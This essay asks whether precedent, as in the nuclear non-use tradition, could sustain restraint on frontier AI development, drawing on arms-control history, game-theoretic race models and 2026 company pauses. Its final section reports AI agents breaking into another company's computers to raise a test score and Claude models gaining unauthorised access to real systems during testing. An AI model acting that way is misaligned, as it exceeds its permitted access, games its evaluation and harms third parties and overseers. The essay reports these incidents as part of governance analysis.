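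Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser, responded by warning of "catastrophic consequences" for Russia if it used nuclear weapons. In October India's defence minister told his Russian counterpart that neither side should resort to them. In November Xi Jinping, receiving the German chancellor in Beijing, called on the world to oppose their use or threatened use. Later that month the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared both inadmissible. William Burns, then director of the CIA, said in December that the concerns of Xi and of India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, were having an effect on the Russians.

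Sullivan's warning was deterrence, since it threatened retaliation by Ukraine's most powerful supporter. The Chinese and Indian objections fit Paul's theory better. Neither country threatened to attack Russia, but both were buying oil that Russia could no longer easily sell in Europe, so losing their goodwill would have hurt Russia badly. However, Burns had an interest in encouraging them to keep objecting, and no known Russian document shows which consideration mattered most. Russia may also have seen little military gain in a nuclear attack on an army spread along hundreds of miles of front.

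Two years later Russia widened its stated conditions. *Кремль використовує ядерну риторику, щоб змусити Захід зупинити українські удари дронами* (2026), a Ukrainian-language report on an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, says the doctrine of November 2024 allows Russia to use nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that threatens the territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The doctrine also allows their use if Russia learns that aircraft, cruise missiles or drones are crossing its border in large numbers. Ukraine has been carrying out intensive strikes for years. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that by November 2026 damage had also crippled a key bridge linking Crimea to Russia.

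That month Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that Ukraine and NATO had crossed the threshold. *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) quotes his article in a Moscow law journal, in which he wrote that they had "already created situations in which Russia considers the possibility" of a nuclear strike. But Medvedev also conceded that the war had so far created no direct need for one, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul (*Medvedev amenință din nou Occidentul cu armele nucleare*). He added that Putin would consider all the circumstances and whether the response was proportionate to the damage.

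Medvedev has little direct power, and the Institute regards his threats as part of a Kremlin campaign to make Western governments restrain Ukraine. His article is still some evidence against a strict taboo in Moscow. He describes a government that considers a nuclear strike, compares it with the harm it has suffered and has so far decided against it, which is roughly what we would expect if non-use is a self-interested tradition.

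Unfulfilled threats probably both strengthen and weaken the tradition. When a state's declared conditions for nuclear use are met and it doesn't fire, others learn more about its restraint than they would from a quiet year. But they also find its next threat harder to believe, and a government that badly wanted to be believed again might see a reason to use a weapon.

Moscow has another reason to hold back, which does not depend on how long nuclear weapons have gone unused. Schelling argued that states had used these weapons successfully for sixty years to gain influence, and that even a new nuclear state such as Iran should find them too valuable to fire, because holding them in reserve could make a great power hesitate to attack. Russia has used its arsenal to make Western governments cautious about arming Ukraine. If it fired a nuclear weapon and Ukraine fought on, it would lose much of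 that influence.

### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Schelling asked in 2005 whether the leaders of India and Pakistan would be "adequately in awe" of their new weapons. He hoped they would share the inhibition against using them or fear retaliation. He worried most that a military emergency might tempt one of them to experiment with limited nuclear use, because they would have no precedent for predicting what would happen next.

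In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and attacked targets there on 7 May. The two countries exchanged missile, drone and artillery fire for four days, and India struck Pakistani air bases, before they agreed to a ceasefire. Neither faced the kind of emergency that Schelling had in mind. Both had nuclear weapons, so deterrence alone, without the tradition, can explain why neither used them.

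The fighting is better evidence of a danger that may grow as the record of non-use lengthens. The longer nuclear threats go unfulfilled, the more force governments may think they can safely use against a nuclear state, and the more likely they are to create an emergency by accident. Modi said after the fighting that India would not tolerate nuclear blackmail. Ukraine's strikes inside Russia carry the same risk. A long-standing tradition may therefore face harder tests than a new one, partly because people trust it.

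### Arms control and testing by the end of 2026

The tradition of non-use is separate from the treaties that limit arsenals, and it survived the Cold War arms race. The collapse of those treaties matters mainly because inspections and negotiations give rivals reason to expect restraint from one another. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an Arms Control Association editorial, Daryl Kimball writes that President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing the treaty's main limits while they negotiated a new agreement. Washington wants it to include China, but Beijing wants the two larger powers to make substantial cuts before it accepts any limit. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each,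 according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

On 19 November 2026 the three presidents met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks without setting a date. The Korea Times reports that Putin acknowledged the declaration was not binding. Medvedev's article came out four days later.

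Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, points out that the same three powers joined Britain and France in a stronger statement in 2022, which also expressed a desire for a world without nuclear weapons. Russia invaded Ukraine about seven weeks later and soon began making nuclear threats. Other governments therefore have little reason to take the new declaration as a sign of restraint.

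The summit is more informative about reputation. Jonathan Eyal, a British defence analyst quoted in The Korea Times, thought Putin had gained an "escape from pariah status". More than three years after the International Criminal Court issued a warrant for Putin's arrest over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, Trump was calling him a friend. Using a nuclear weapon would shock the world more than the invasion did. But if a great power can recover this much standing in under five years, the reputational damage from nuclear use may also fade sooner than Paul supposes.

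The moratorium on explosive testing is under more direct strain. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which Schelling valued as a symbol, has 179 ratifications, according to *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ. It is still not in force because 44 named states must all ratify it first. *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*, a report by the Peruvian broadcaster Panamericana, lists the United States, China and Israel among the states that never ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea among those that never signed. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, leaving Britain and France as the only nuclear-armed states whose ratifications still stand.

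In the autumn of 2025, Trump directed the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy tests the weapons, and that it does so in many ways that involve no nuclear explosion. Later statements by senior officials did not settle whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flight tests. A year later, Panamericana reported that the Russian diplomat Mikhail Ulyanov thought it too optimistic to rule out new tests and repeated Putin's warning that Russia would respond to any test by another power.

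Experts interviewed for Losey's *Experts* (2025) agreed that if the United States resumed full tests, other nations would follow and gain a chance to catch up in nuclear knowledge. This is the self-interested argument from precedent. It applies more easily to testing than to use, because a rival would benefit from its own tests soon and fairly predictably.

Suspicion may do as much harm to the testing moratorium as an open test, because a government that cannot tell whether its rival has broken a rule may abandon the rule itself. The United States is trying to get better at detecting a kind of test that China is alleged to conduct in secret. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, describes an experiment that used ordinary explosives to imitate a "decoupled" test, in which a large underground cavity muffles the shock of a nuclear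 explosion. Nobody could hide a nuclear attack on an army or a city, which is one reason to expect the record of non-use to outlast the moratorium.

### Would a small, precise weapon count as a breach?

The calculation about ageing assumes that everyone agrees on what the record of non-use represents. Goddard and Larkin give reasons to doubt this. They criticize recent research for sorting the causes of non-use into self-interest and morality and then treating each as a single cause. They find several causes under these headings, and argue that accurate, low-yield nuclear weapons would affect them in opposite ways.

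Under self-interest, they distinguish how much damage retaliation would do from how credible the threat is. Eisenhower's policy of "massive retaliation" threatened enormous destruction, but critics thought an enemy might not believe it, because it left the United States to choose between surrender and suicide. China long threatened much less. It pledged to fire a small number of weapons if anyone attacked its mainland. Outsiders could easily believe this pledge, although they wondered how many of China's missiles would survive to be fired.

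The weapons have since become much more accurate. The Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, has a yield of 300 kilotons and an estimated error of 120 to 200 metres. The new B61-12 bomb can have a yield as low as 0.3 kilotons, and its guidance may bring it within five metres of the target. Goddard and Larkin cite an estimate by Lieber and Press that an American attack on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people with Minuteman warheads and perhaps as few as 700 with precise weapons. They stress that any nuclear weapon would still kill a great many people in a city.

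A leader who expects a nuclear strike to kill 700 people has less reason to hold back than one who expects it to kill millions. He may also think that the enemy will reply weakly or not at all. If the enemy's weapons are precise too, a reply would do less damage, so the risk of a reply deters him less. William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in 2017 that he could not imagine recommending a nuclear first strike, because it would probably end civilisation. General James Cartwright, who had commanded American nuclear forces, said in an interview that year that real precision could make the weapons more usable.

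Supporters of precise weapons answer that only believable threats deter an enemy. A president might well respond to a small Russian nuclear attack with a small weapon, but would be unlikely to use one that would start a general war. For this reason, the US government's 2018 review of nuclear policy called for low-yield warheads on submarine missiles. But very accurate weapons are also dangerous, because an opponent who fears losing his arsenal to a surprise attack may fire first.

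The moral causes also differ in how they apply to small weapons. People who think all nuclear weapons are wrong should object to a small one as much as a large one. Others object mainly to killing civilians, following the rule that armies must not target them and must keep unintended civilian deaths in proportion to the military purpose. They would have less reason to object to a small weapon.

| What restrains the leader | Expected effect of precise, low-yield weapons |
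|---|---|
| Cost of retaliation | Use more likely, because nuclear war looks less destructive |
| Credibility of retaliation | Use less likely, because threats are easier to believe |
| Taboo on all nuclear weapons | Little change |
| Protection of civilians | Use more likely, because fewer civilians would die |
| Norm contestation | Depends on whose arguments win support |

Larkin and Goddard think researchers have neglected *norm contestation*, the continuing argument over which moral rules apply to a case and what they mean. Their paper *Five Questions on the Logic of Nuclear Nonuse* (2025) gives the example of a government choosing between a small nuclear strike and a long conventional war. One adviser could call the strike unacceptable because it is nuclear, and another could defend it because fewer people would die. Both would be making moral arguments, so strong moral feeling alone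 would not settle the matter.

Such arguments have changed norms before. Drones and guided weapons let governments kill chosen individuals at little risk to themselves. Supporters presented the practice as self-defence that spared civilians, and this weakened the norm against assassination. In the 1980s American Catholic bishops condemned nuclear deterrence because it relied on mass slaughter, and the strategist Albert Wohlstetter replied that their objection was a reason to build more accurate nuclear weapons.

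Goddard and Larkin see the same problem in the campaign for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The campaigners call the weapons indiscriminate, so a government with a precise nuclear weapon can answer that its weapon is not. The campaign could then help replace the line between nuclear and conventional weapons with one between precise and imprecise weapons, which is the opposite of what the campaigners want.

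This is possible but not established. When asked what precise weapons and the decline of arms control mean for non-use, Goddard said "nobody knows". The comparison with drones is also imperfect. Governments made targeted killing familiar through many small strikes, but even the smallest nuclear attack would be the first since 1945, and everyone would notice it. A survey by Smetana and Onderco, which Goddard and Larkin cite, found that Russian respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, so their objection could not have been to civilian deaths.

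Still, eighty years of non-use would give little protection against a precise nuclear strike if enough governments accepted it as a different kind of act from those that states had avoided. They would see no broken rule and have no reason to change their expectations. A government that wanted to be free to make such a strike could prepare, as Dulles tried to, by changing how people described nuclear weapons long before it used one. This change could also happen unintentionally. In 2013 the Obama administration pledged that American nuclear plans would not intentionally target civilians, and Goddard and Larkin suggest that even this promise may have shifted attention from whether a weapon is nuclear to how carefully a state aims it.

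## Could precedent sustain limits on frontier AI development?

The tradition of non-use restrains governments that already own a weapon and must decide whether to fire it. A limit on frontier AI would usually apply earlier, when a company or government decides whether to train a more capable system. Precedent can sustain such a limit only if the developer expects to lose more than it gains by breaking it. In the earlier formula, a state refrains if its gain, G, is no larger than the immediate damage to its reputation, R, plus a later yearly loss, L, weighted by how much it cares about future years. All four terms look different for an AI developer.

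### The formula applied to an AI developer

A company that trains a better model can sell it, use it to attract investors and engineers, and use it to help build the next one. A government might gain economic or military power. Most of the officers who considered nuclear attacks in Korea or Vietnam were much less sure what they would gain. For an AI developer, G also includes avoiding a loss. A developer that stands still while others advance falls behind them, whereas a nuclear state that holds back stays as strong as before if another state fires a weapon in a distant war. A rival's breach therefore makes G larger, so the temptation to break the limit is strongest just as the limit begins to fail.

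A company that releases a much better model would probably suffer little immediate damage to its reputation and may even benefit, because such releases tend to win customers and admiration. Other governments would condemn a nuclear attack because everyone knows what the limit is, but nobody can break a limit on AI until someone declares one. Scientists who warn about AI could act as Paul's reputation arbiters, but they would have to persuade customers and investors who profit from the product.

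The future loss from setting a bad precedent depends on what rivals would have done anyway. In the earlier example, that loss was worth 90 today to a patient state that trusted the others, and about 26 if it saw a one-in-five chance each year that somebody else would break the rule. If the chance is one in two, the figure falls to about 8. A developer convinced that a rival will press ahead therefore has almost no reason to worry about the precedent it sets.

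An AI system that escaped its makers' control could ruin them along with everyone else, so a selfish developer has a reason for caution even if no one would follow its example. Nuclear attacks on non-nuclear states carried no comparable risk to the attacker, apart from drifting fallout. Fear of losing control is a form of self-deterrence, but it has little to do with precedent.

Developers may also have short horizons, because companies must keep raising money and elected governments face the next vote. They may even believe that the race will end. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the finding in its title from a contest of this kind. In each round, two players choose between a safe move, which takes them one step forward and costs 1, and an unsafe move, which takes them one and a half steps. The game lasts at least five rounds and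 then has a one-in-five chance of ending after each, so the discount factor is 0.8 and an average game lasts nine rounds. The prize in each round is 4, or at most 36 over an average game, while the final prize is 100. A government that expects permanent victory for the first state to reach superintelligence is in a similar position and has little reason to care what others will do afterwards.

### When would selfish rivals slow down together?

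In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two profit-seeking firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the capabilities of a firm that races. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's progress raises its own profits and lowers its rival's.

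If the risk is low, both firms race, and a permanent agreement to keep pace with safety research cannot hold. If the risk is high, racing forever is not stable, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. At intermediate risk, both patterns are stable, because each firm races if it expects the other to race and keeps pace with safety research if it expects the other to.

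Suppose, using invented numbers, that each firm discounts the future at 30 per cent a year, that a year of racing raises a firm's profits by 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by 10 per cent, and that safety research moves at half the speed of racing. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster is the same however far the leader gets ahead of safety research. If that risk is below 5 per cent, racing is stable and keeping pace with safety research is not. Above 10 per cent, racing is no longer stable. At 7 per cent, both patterns are stable, even though keeping pace forever is worth four years of current profit to each firm and racing forever is worth only 3.7.

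In this middle range, precedent could matter a great deal because, as in Lewis's theory of convention, it would lead each party to expect one of two stable patterns. Firms that had paced development for several years would have reason to expect more pacing, just as firms that had always raced would expect more racing. But a good record cannot create the incentive to pace. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sustain permanent pacing by basing their decisions only on current capabilities and the current state of safety research. A threat to race forever after any breach works under the same condition, so remembering past conduct would not sustain a limit when the risk is too low.

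Starting a record of restraint might do the leader little harm. In one example, a leader that slows down alone, lets a racing rival catch up and then races again ends up only about 1.5 per cent worse off than if it had never slowed. Waiting to slow down is dangerous, though, because if safety research falls too far behind, the leader would have to pause for too long and so races forever.

Quick detection would help to deter a breach, because a firm that broke the limit would gain no lead if its rival saw the breach at once and started racing too. A nuclear attacker, by contrast, has its military gain before anyone can respond. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms develop models internally and that rivals learn about them only on release. With the numbers above and a 7 per cent risk, a firm gains by breaking the limit if rivals take more than about two years to find out. At 5.5 per cent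 the threshold is five months, and above 10 per cent breaking the limit brings no gain, however long the delay.

In the preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar middle range for two states that decide once whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence. In their model, a winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Their formulas imply that, if the states are equally matched, see no value in second place and have little doubt about what it takes to win, a state will keep to a mutual pause if it thinks catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely would be good. It will pause while its rival races only if it thinks catastrophe would be at least about nine times as bad. If the loser would still get 30 per cent of the value of winning, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

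The states in the model choose only once, so neither can set a precedent, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation. They also argue that governments increasingly believe losing control would do serious harm, citing opinion polls, open letters and new safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what a government would give up for a pause. Both models assume that the rivals agree on how dangerous the technology is. If one developer puts the yearly risk at 3 per cent and another at 8, the first will race, and the second can do little to stop it by setting a good example.

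### Nuclear use and AI training compared

| Condition | Using a nuclear weapon | Training a more capable AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | One explosion that nobody can hide | Gradual progress, partly inside companies |
| Temptation | Perhaps ten serious occasions in eighty years | Every new training run |
| Substitute | Conventional weapons | No close one, since older models lose ground |
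| Parties | Nine states | Several states and many firms |
| Remembered catastrophe | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | None on that scale |
| What the party gives up | One use of a weapon it keeps | The system and everything it could do |

Schelling's argument that "none" is easier to keep than "a few" does not help here, because developers have already trained a long series of models, each somewhat better than the last. A limit would have to stop the series at a particular point, and a developer could always ask why the next small step is worse than the previous one.

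Frequent temptation to break a limit could help sustain it or destroy it. If developers kept the limit every month, they would soon learn what to expect of one another, as drivers do in daily traffic. But if developers have a 99 per cent chance of resisting each temptation, the chance of an unbroken record is about 90 per cent after ten temptations and only 37 per cent after a hundred. Five developers that each faced one such decision a month would reach a hundred in under two years.

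Conventional weapons made nuclear restraint much easier. Britain retook the Falklands without nuclear weapons, and Eisenhower's warships kept Quemoy supplied. A developer that stops training new models can still improve and sell its existing ones, but that is a poor substitute if customers switch to a rival's better model. The nuclear states also kept their arsenals, and Schelling thought they gained influence from weapons they never fired, whereas a developer gains no such influence from a model that nobody trains.

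The involvement of companies also has an advantage, since a government can restrain the firms in its own territory by law, which no authority can do to nuclear states. Limits on firms within one country therefore need not rely on precedent alone. Restraint is harder between governments, each of which may see its own firms as national assets.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI. She sorts them into early control of the technology, security strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. She has no separate category for the tradition of non-use. Common objections to the analogy in these works are that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, that software is hard to monitor, that private firms lead AI development and that AI changes faster than institutions can. Several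 works also point out that AI has produced no consensus like the one that followed Hiroshima.

The last objection matters most for Paul's account. His explanation begins with the horrendous effects of nuclear weapons, which people knew about because two cities had suffered them. Warnings about AI rest on forecasts that experts dispute, and a government that rejects the forecasts has no reason to expect condemnation. A serious but limited accident might supply the missing evidence, but nobody can plan on having one or be sure that it would be limited.

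Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the two technologies differ. Researchers can use its concepts to describe rivalry, and it can help them consider bold proposals and anticipate what is likely to fail. One example of failure is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it, according to one account she cites, because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. A limit on AI that froze the leader's advantage would probably look much the same to whoever was second.

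### Limits that precedent might protect

Precedent is most likely to sustain limits on acts that are nearly as discrete and public as a nuclear explosion. Governments or companies could declare a ban on training any model with more than a stated amount of computation, or a developer could announce that it had built a model and would not release it. Each limit would be either kept or broken, and others could learn from the result.

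A training threshold would be arbitrary, but it could still work, because the players in Schelling's prize game could all choose a number that somebody had already announced. A more serious difficulty is that engineers may learn to train more capable models with the same computation. The threshold would then allow increasingly capable models unless governments lowered it, and each revision would remind developers that it can change.

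Someone would also have to check compliance with the limits. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who studied how states verified nuclear arms control and thinks that verifying AI agreements could be manageable if inspectors focus on physical inputs such as chips. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. A trained model also consists of numbers that someone could copy and release, which has no close nuclear parallel.

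Limits on nuclear testing are a better precedent for limits on AI development than non-use is, since testing is a step in development. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that test bans probably helped stop nuclear weapons from becoming ever more powerful, and notes that the largest explosion took place in 1961. More accurate missiles also made giant bombs less useful, so the bans explain only part of the change. The essay also cites the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty against biological weapons but went on developing them. Outsiders could detect a large nuclear test from thousands of miles away but could not see into a laboratory, and an AI training run looks more like laboratory work.

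Release is easier to observe than training. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, by the research group AI Impacts, concludes that discouraging deployment can slow development over the long term, at least by slowing the fall in costs. The effect may be weaker for AI because a developer might use an unreleased model to write software or design its successor, and so would give up only part of the gain by not releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh leave out this possibility in their analysis of hidden models, where they assume that an unreleased model earns nothing.

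### Technologies that were left unbuilt

States have also held back from developing weapons and other technologies. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, collects cases in which people delayed or abandoned a promising technology. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they began or considered. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive dust. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built, and treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, dropped a ten-year effort to build "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

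Only some of these decisions resemble self-deterrence. Maas finds that people often stopped because a project looked unworkable, cost too much or its backers lost a bureaucratic fight. In a few cases, they seem to have worried about risk, treaty commitments, international standing or public pressure. He thinks historians undercount restraint because unbuilt weapons leave few traces and historians tend to assume afterwards that the weapons would never have worked. The lack of records also makes it easy to mistake a budget cut for a principled decision. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, many of which he says need much more analysis.

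The nuclear programmes are the most impressive of these cases because the technology clearly worked. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* observes that only nine countries have the bomb, although even North Korea and Pakistan managed to build one. But about two dozen others keep the option open by retaining some of the means to build one. Some states that gave up their programmes, such as South Korea, had American protection as a substitute for their own bomb, and no government has offered AI developers an equivalent.

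Geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, may be the clearest case of a norm that stopped a technology at the research stage. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion. The countries with the most to gain have not pursued it. They cite a lack of research, and climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented that research. However, a company that trains a better AI model keeps much more of the gain than a country that paid for geoengineering would, because the benefits of a cooler planet would be spread over the whole world.

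Maas himself doubts that past restraint offers a reliable model for AI. Restraint was easier when a technology needed long development with an uncertain reward and no profitable products along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent in AI, which also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible.

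### Why a record would be hard to start

The nuclear record offers little guidance on how to begin a tradition of restraint. Truman and Eisenhower held back mostly because of practical obstacles and worried allies, and their restraint gave Johnson the nineteen-year record he could appeal to. AI developers face fewer such accidental obstacles, and most of their potential gains come with each new model.

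Something other than precedent would therefore have to keep the limit in place while it was new. Law could do it within one country, and a widely shared fear of disaster might do it between rivals. People who want a ban on superintelligence mostly rely on enforcement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that quotes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent, would bar its members from developing superintelligence or seeking to, and would deny outsiders the chips that might let them build it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls monitoring and enforcement necessary and accepts that governments may have to use military force. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects, as in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), likewise rely on deterrence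 rather than precedent.

Supporters of a ban may be right that enforcement has to come first. But a state that obeys only because others would bomb its data centres adds little to a tradition, since its obedience doesn't show what it would do without the threat. Enforcement could still give governments time to get used to the limit and begin to count on it.

### Promising not to use powerful AI against other states

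A pledge about using a powerful system would be closer to nuclear non-use than a pledge not to build one. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. They worry that a rival might start a preventive war because it fears AI will give the United States a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lasting ability to get its way in every field. They think it is far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but a frightened government might attack anyway.

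The simplest measure is a public promise, which works through *audience costs*, the damage a government suffers for breaking its word. This is close to Paul's reputational mechanism, and Patell and Guest agree that a reputation for restraint makes a promise more believable. But the promise must bind a future government that may have much more power and either different leaders or the same leaders with new ambitions. Foreign governments punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might "outgrow the international system entirely". American voters might not punish a leader for deceiving an adversary, particularly if the country gained by it.

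They model this as a game in three steps. State A promises not to exploit an advantage it expects to gain, State B decides whether to attack, and if B doesn't, A gains the advantage and decides whether to keep its promise. An aggressive government keeps its promise only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from domination. If it values domination at 100 and would lose 30 by breaking the promise, B can't rely on the promise. Spending money in advance to prove good intentions doesn't help either, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding an early attack and would pay the same sum.

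Patell and Guest propose combining several modest measures. Congress could take more control over first strikes and covert action, presidents could appoint officials with a history of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and developers could write that respect into the documents that set out how their models should behave. More speculatively, the United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if Washington broke its word, so the penalty would be a loss of property instead of reputation. But AI might make the United States rich enough not to miss the chips, or powerful enough to take them back by force.

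Patell and Guest concede that a credible promise would be very hard to make if rivals were sure that the advantage was coming and that Washington would abuse it. Rivals who are uncertain on either point need only enough reassurance to keep them from starting a war. If they expect to catch up eventually, the promise does not have to last forever. Patell and Guest leave open whether preserving a balance of AI capabilities would be a better way to avoid such a war than restraint.

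The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is the nearest historical test. The United States did not use it to subdue the Soviet Union, but the American stockpile was still small, and the country needed its European allies. A rival deciding whether to trust an American promise about AI would have to guess how Washington would behave without those limits.

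## Have AI developers and governments begun to build a record of restraint?

Most of the possible examples from 2026 come from two American companies: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Between February and November each stopped or delayed some of its work, and the heads of both said that the industry should slow down.

Rivals can learn from a developer's restraint only if the developer had a reason to go ahead and others could see that it held back. The restraint is better evidence of a tradition if the developer acted partly for its reputation or to set an example, if rivals also held back, and if the restraint lasted. The table applies these five tests to companies' voluntary measures.

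| Measure | Real temptation? | Visible? | Precedent or reputation a stated reason? | Did rivals follow? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause training if safeguards fell behind (2023) | Never tested | Yes | Yes, precedent | Yes, with similar frameworks | No, Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 |
| OpenAI's first training pause (July–August) | Yes | Yes | No | Anthropic paused some work after its own incidents | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
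| Anthropic's halted tests and training environments (August) | Some | Mostly afterwards | No | OpenAI had already paused | Several weeks, with a few exceptions |
| OpenAI's second training pause (September) | Yes | The start, but not the end | No | No known case | 11 days |
| OpenAI's withholding of its model GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Yes | Yes | No | No clear case | A newer version came out in seven weeks |

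### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, listed levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help someone make biological weapons, and the safeguards a model would need at each level. Anthropic wrote, as quoted in PC Gamer, that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures.

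Anthropic (2026) explained that it had adopted the policy partly in the hope of a "race to the top", in which other companies would adopt similar policies that might later become industry standards or inform laws. Within a few months of the policy's adoption, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had broadly similar frameworks. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish such documents. The rivals may have had reasons of their own, but this is the clearest case of one AI developer's restraint spreading to others. However, the practice that spread was publishing a framework, which is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping a training run.

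On 24 February 2026 Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy, which dropped the pledge to pause before any occasion to keep it had arisen. Anthropic wrote that it was changing the policy before reaching the higher levels because one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for them alone. For example, the highest standard for protecting a model from theft aims to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND, an American research institute, calls that standard "currently not possible".

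The news site Semafor reports a second reason, which an Anthropic executive gave to TIME. The executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In 2023 Anthropic had hoped its example would change what competitors did, but by 2026 it was treating their conduct as fixed, which left it little reason to set one. Any developer with a competitor could use the same argument at any time.

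Anthropic also found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Under Schelling's theory, such a limit would be hard to maintain, because rivals can hardly hold one another to it if a company cannot tell whether its own model has crossed it.

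*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards it already had. It turned some stricter ones into recommendations for the whole industry. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety goals and grade itself on them, and to report on risk every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some circumstances. These measures may well make its models safer. But only the pledge committed the company to stopping, so it was the part that most resembled non-use.

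Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Some of the changes may have been minor, but rivals can't rely much on a rule that its author revises so often.

Withdrawing the pledge does not seem to have hurt Anthropic's business. Almost seven months later, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the AI race. It was preparing to go public and had been profitable for two straight quarters.

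### Pauses after accidents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its *agents*, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. To get a higher score, the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally".

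OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research where they could execute code or reach the internet. For two weeks it also paused *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it meant to release. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges "great cost and delays". The company estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20 per cent as much computing power as the models being monitored. OpenAI therefore had a real incentive to carry on, and it gave something up by stopping.

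An airline that grounds its aircraft after a crash gives something up, but we would call that repair rather than restraint. OpenAI had let its agents attack another company, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws. The reasons it gave for pausing concerned its own safeguards, and it restarted once it was satisfied with them. A purely selfish company with no interest in setting a precedent would probably have done much the same.

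Anthropic took similar measures in August, after disclosing on 30 July three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused outside testing of its unreleased models' hacking abilities, briefly paused its own tests, and for several weeks suspended the riskier simulated tasks on which it trains models. By 31 August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, though some high-risk tasks were still waiting for a human review.

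OpenAI's disclosure of a failure led Anthropic to check its own test records, a much quicker effect than any pause has had. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the United States Congress, notes that Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after the disclosure. The earliest incident Anthropic found dated from April.

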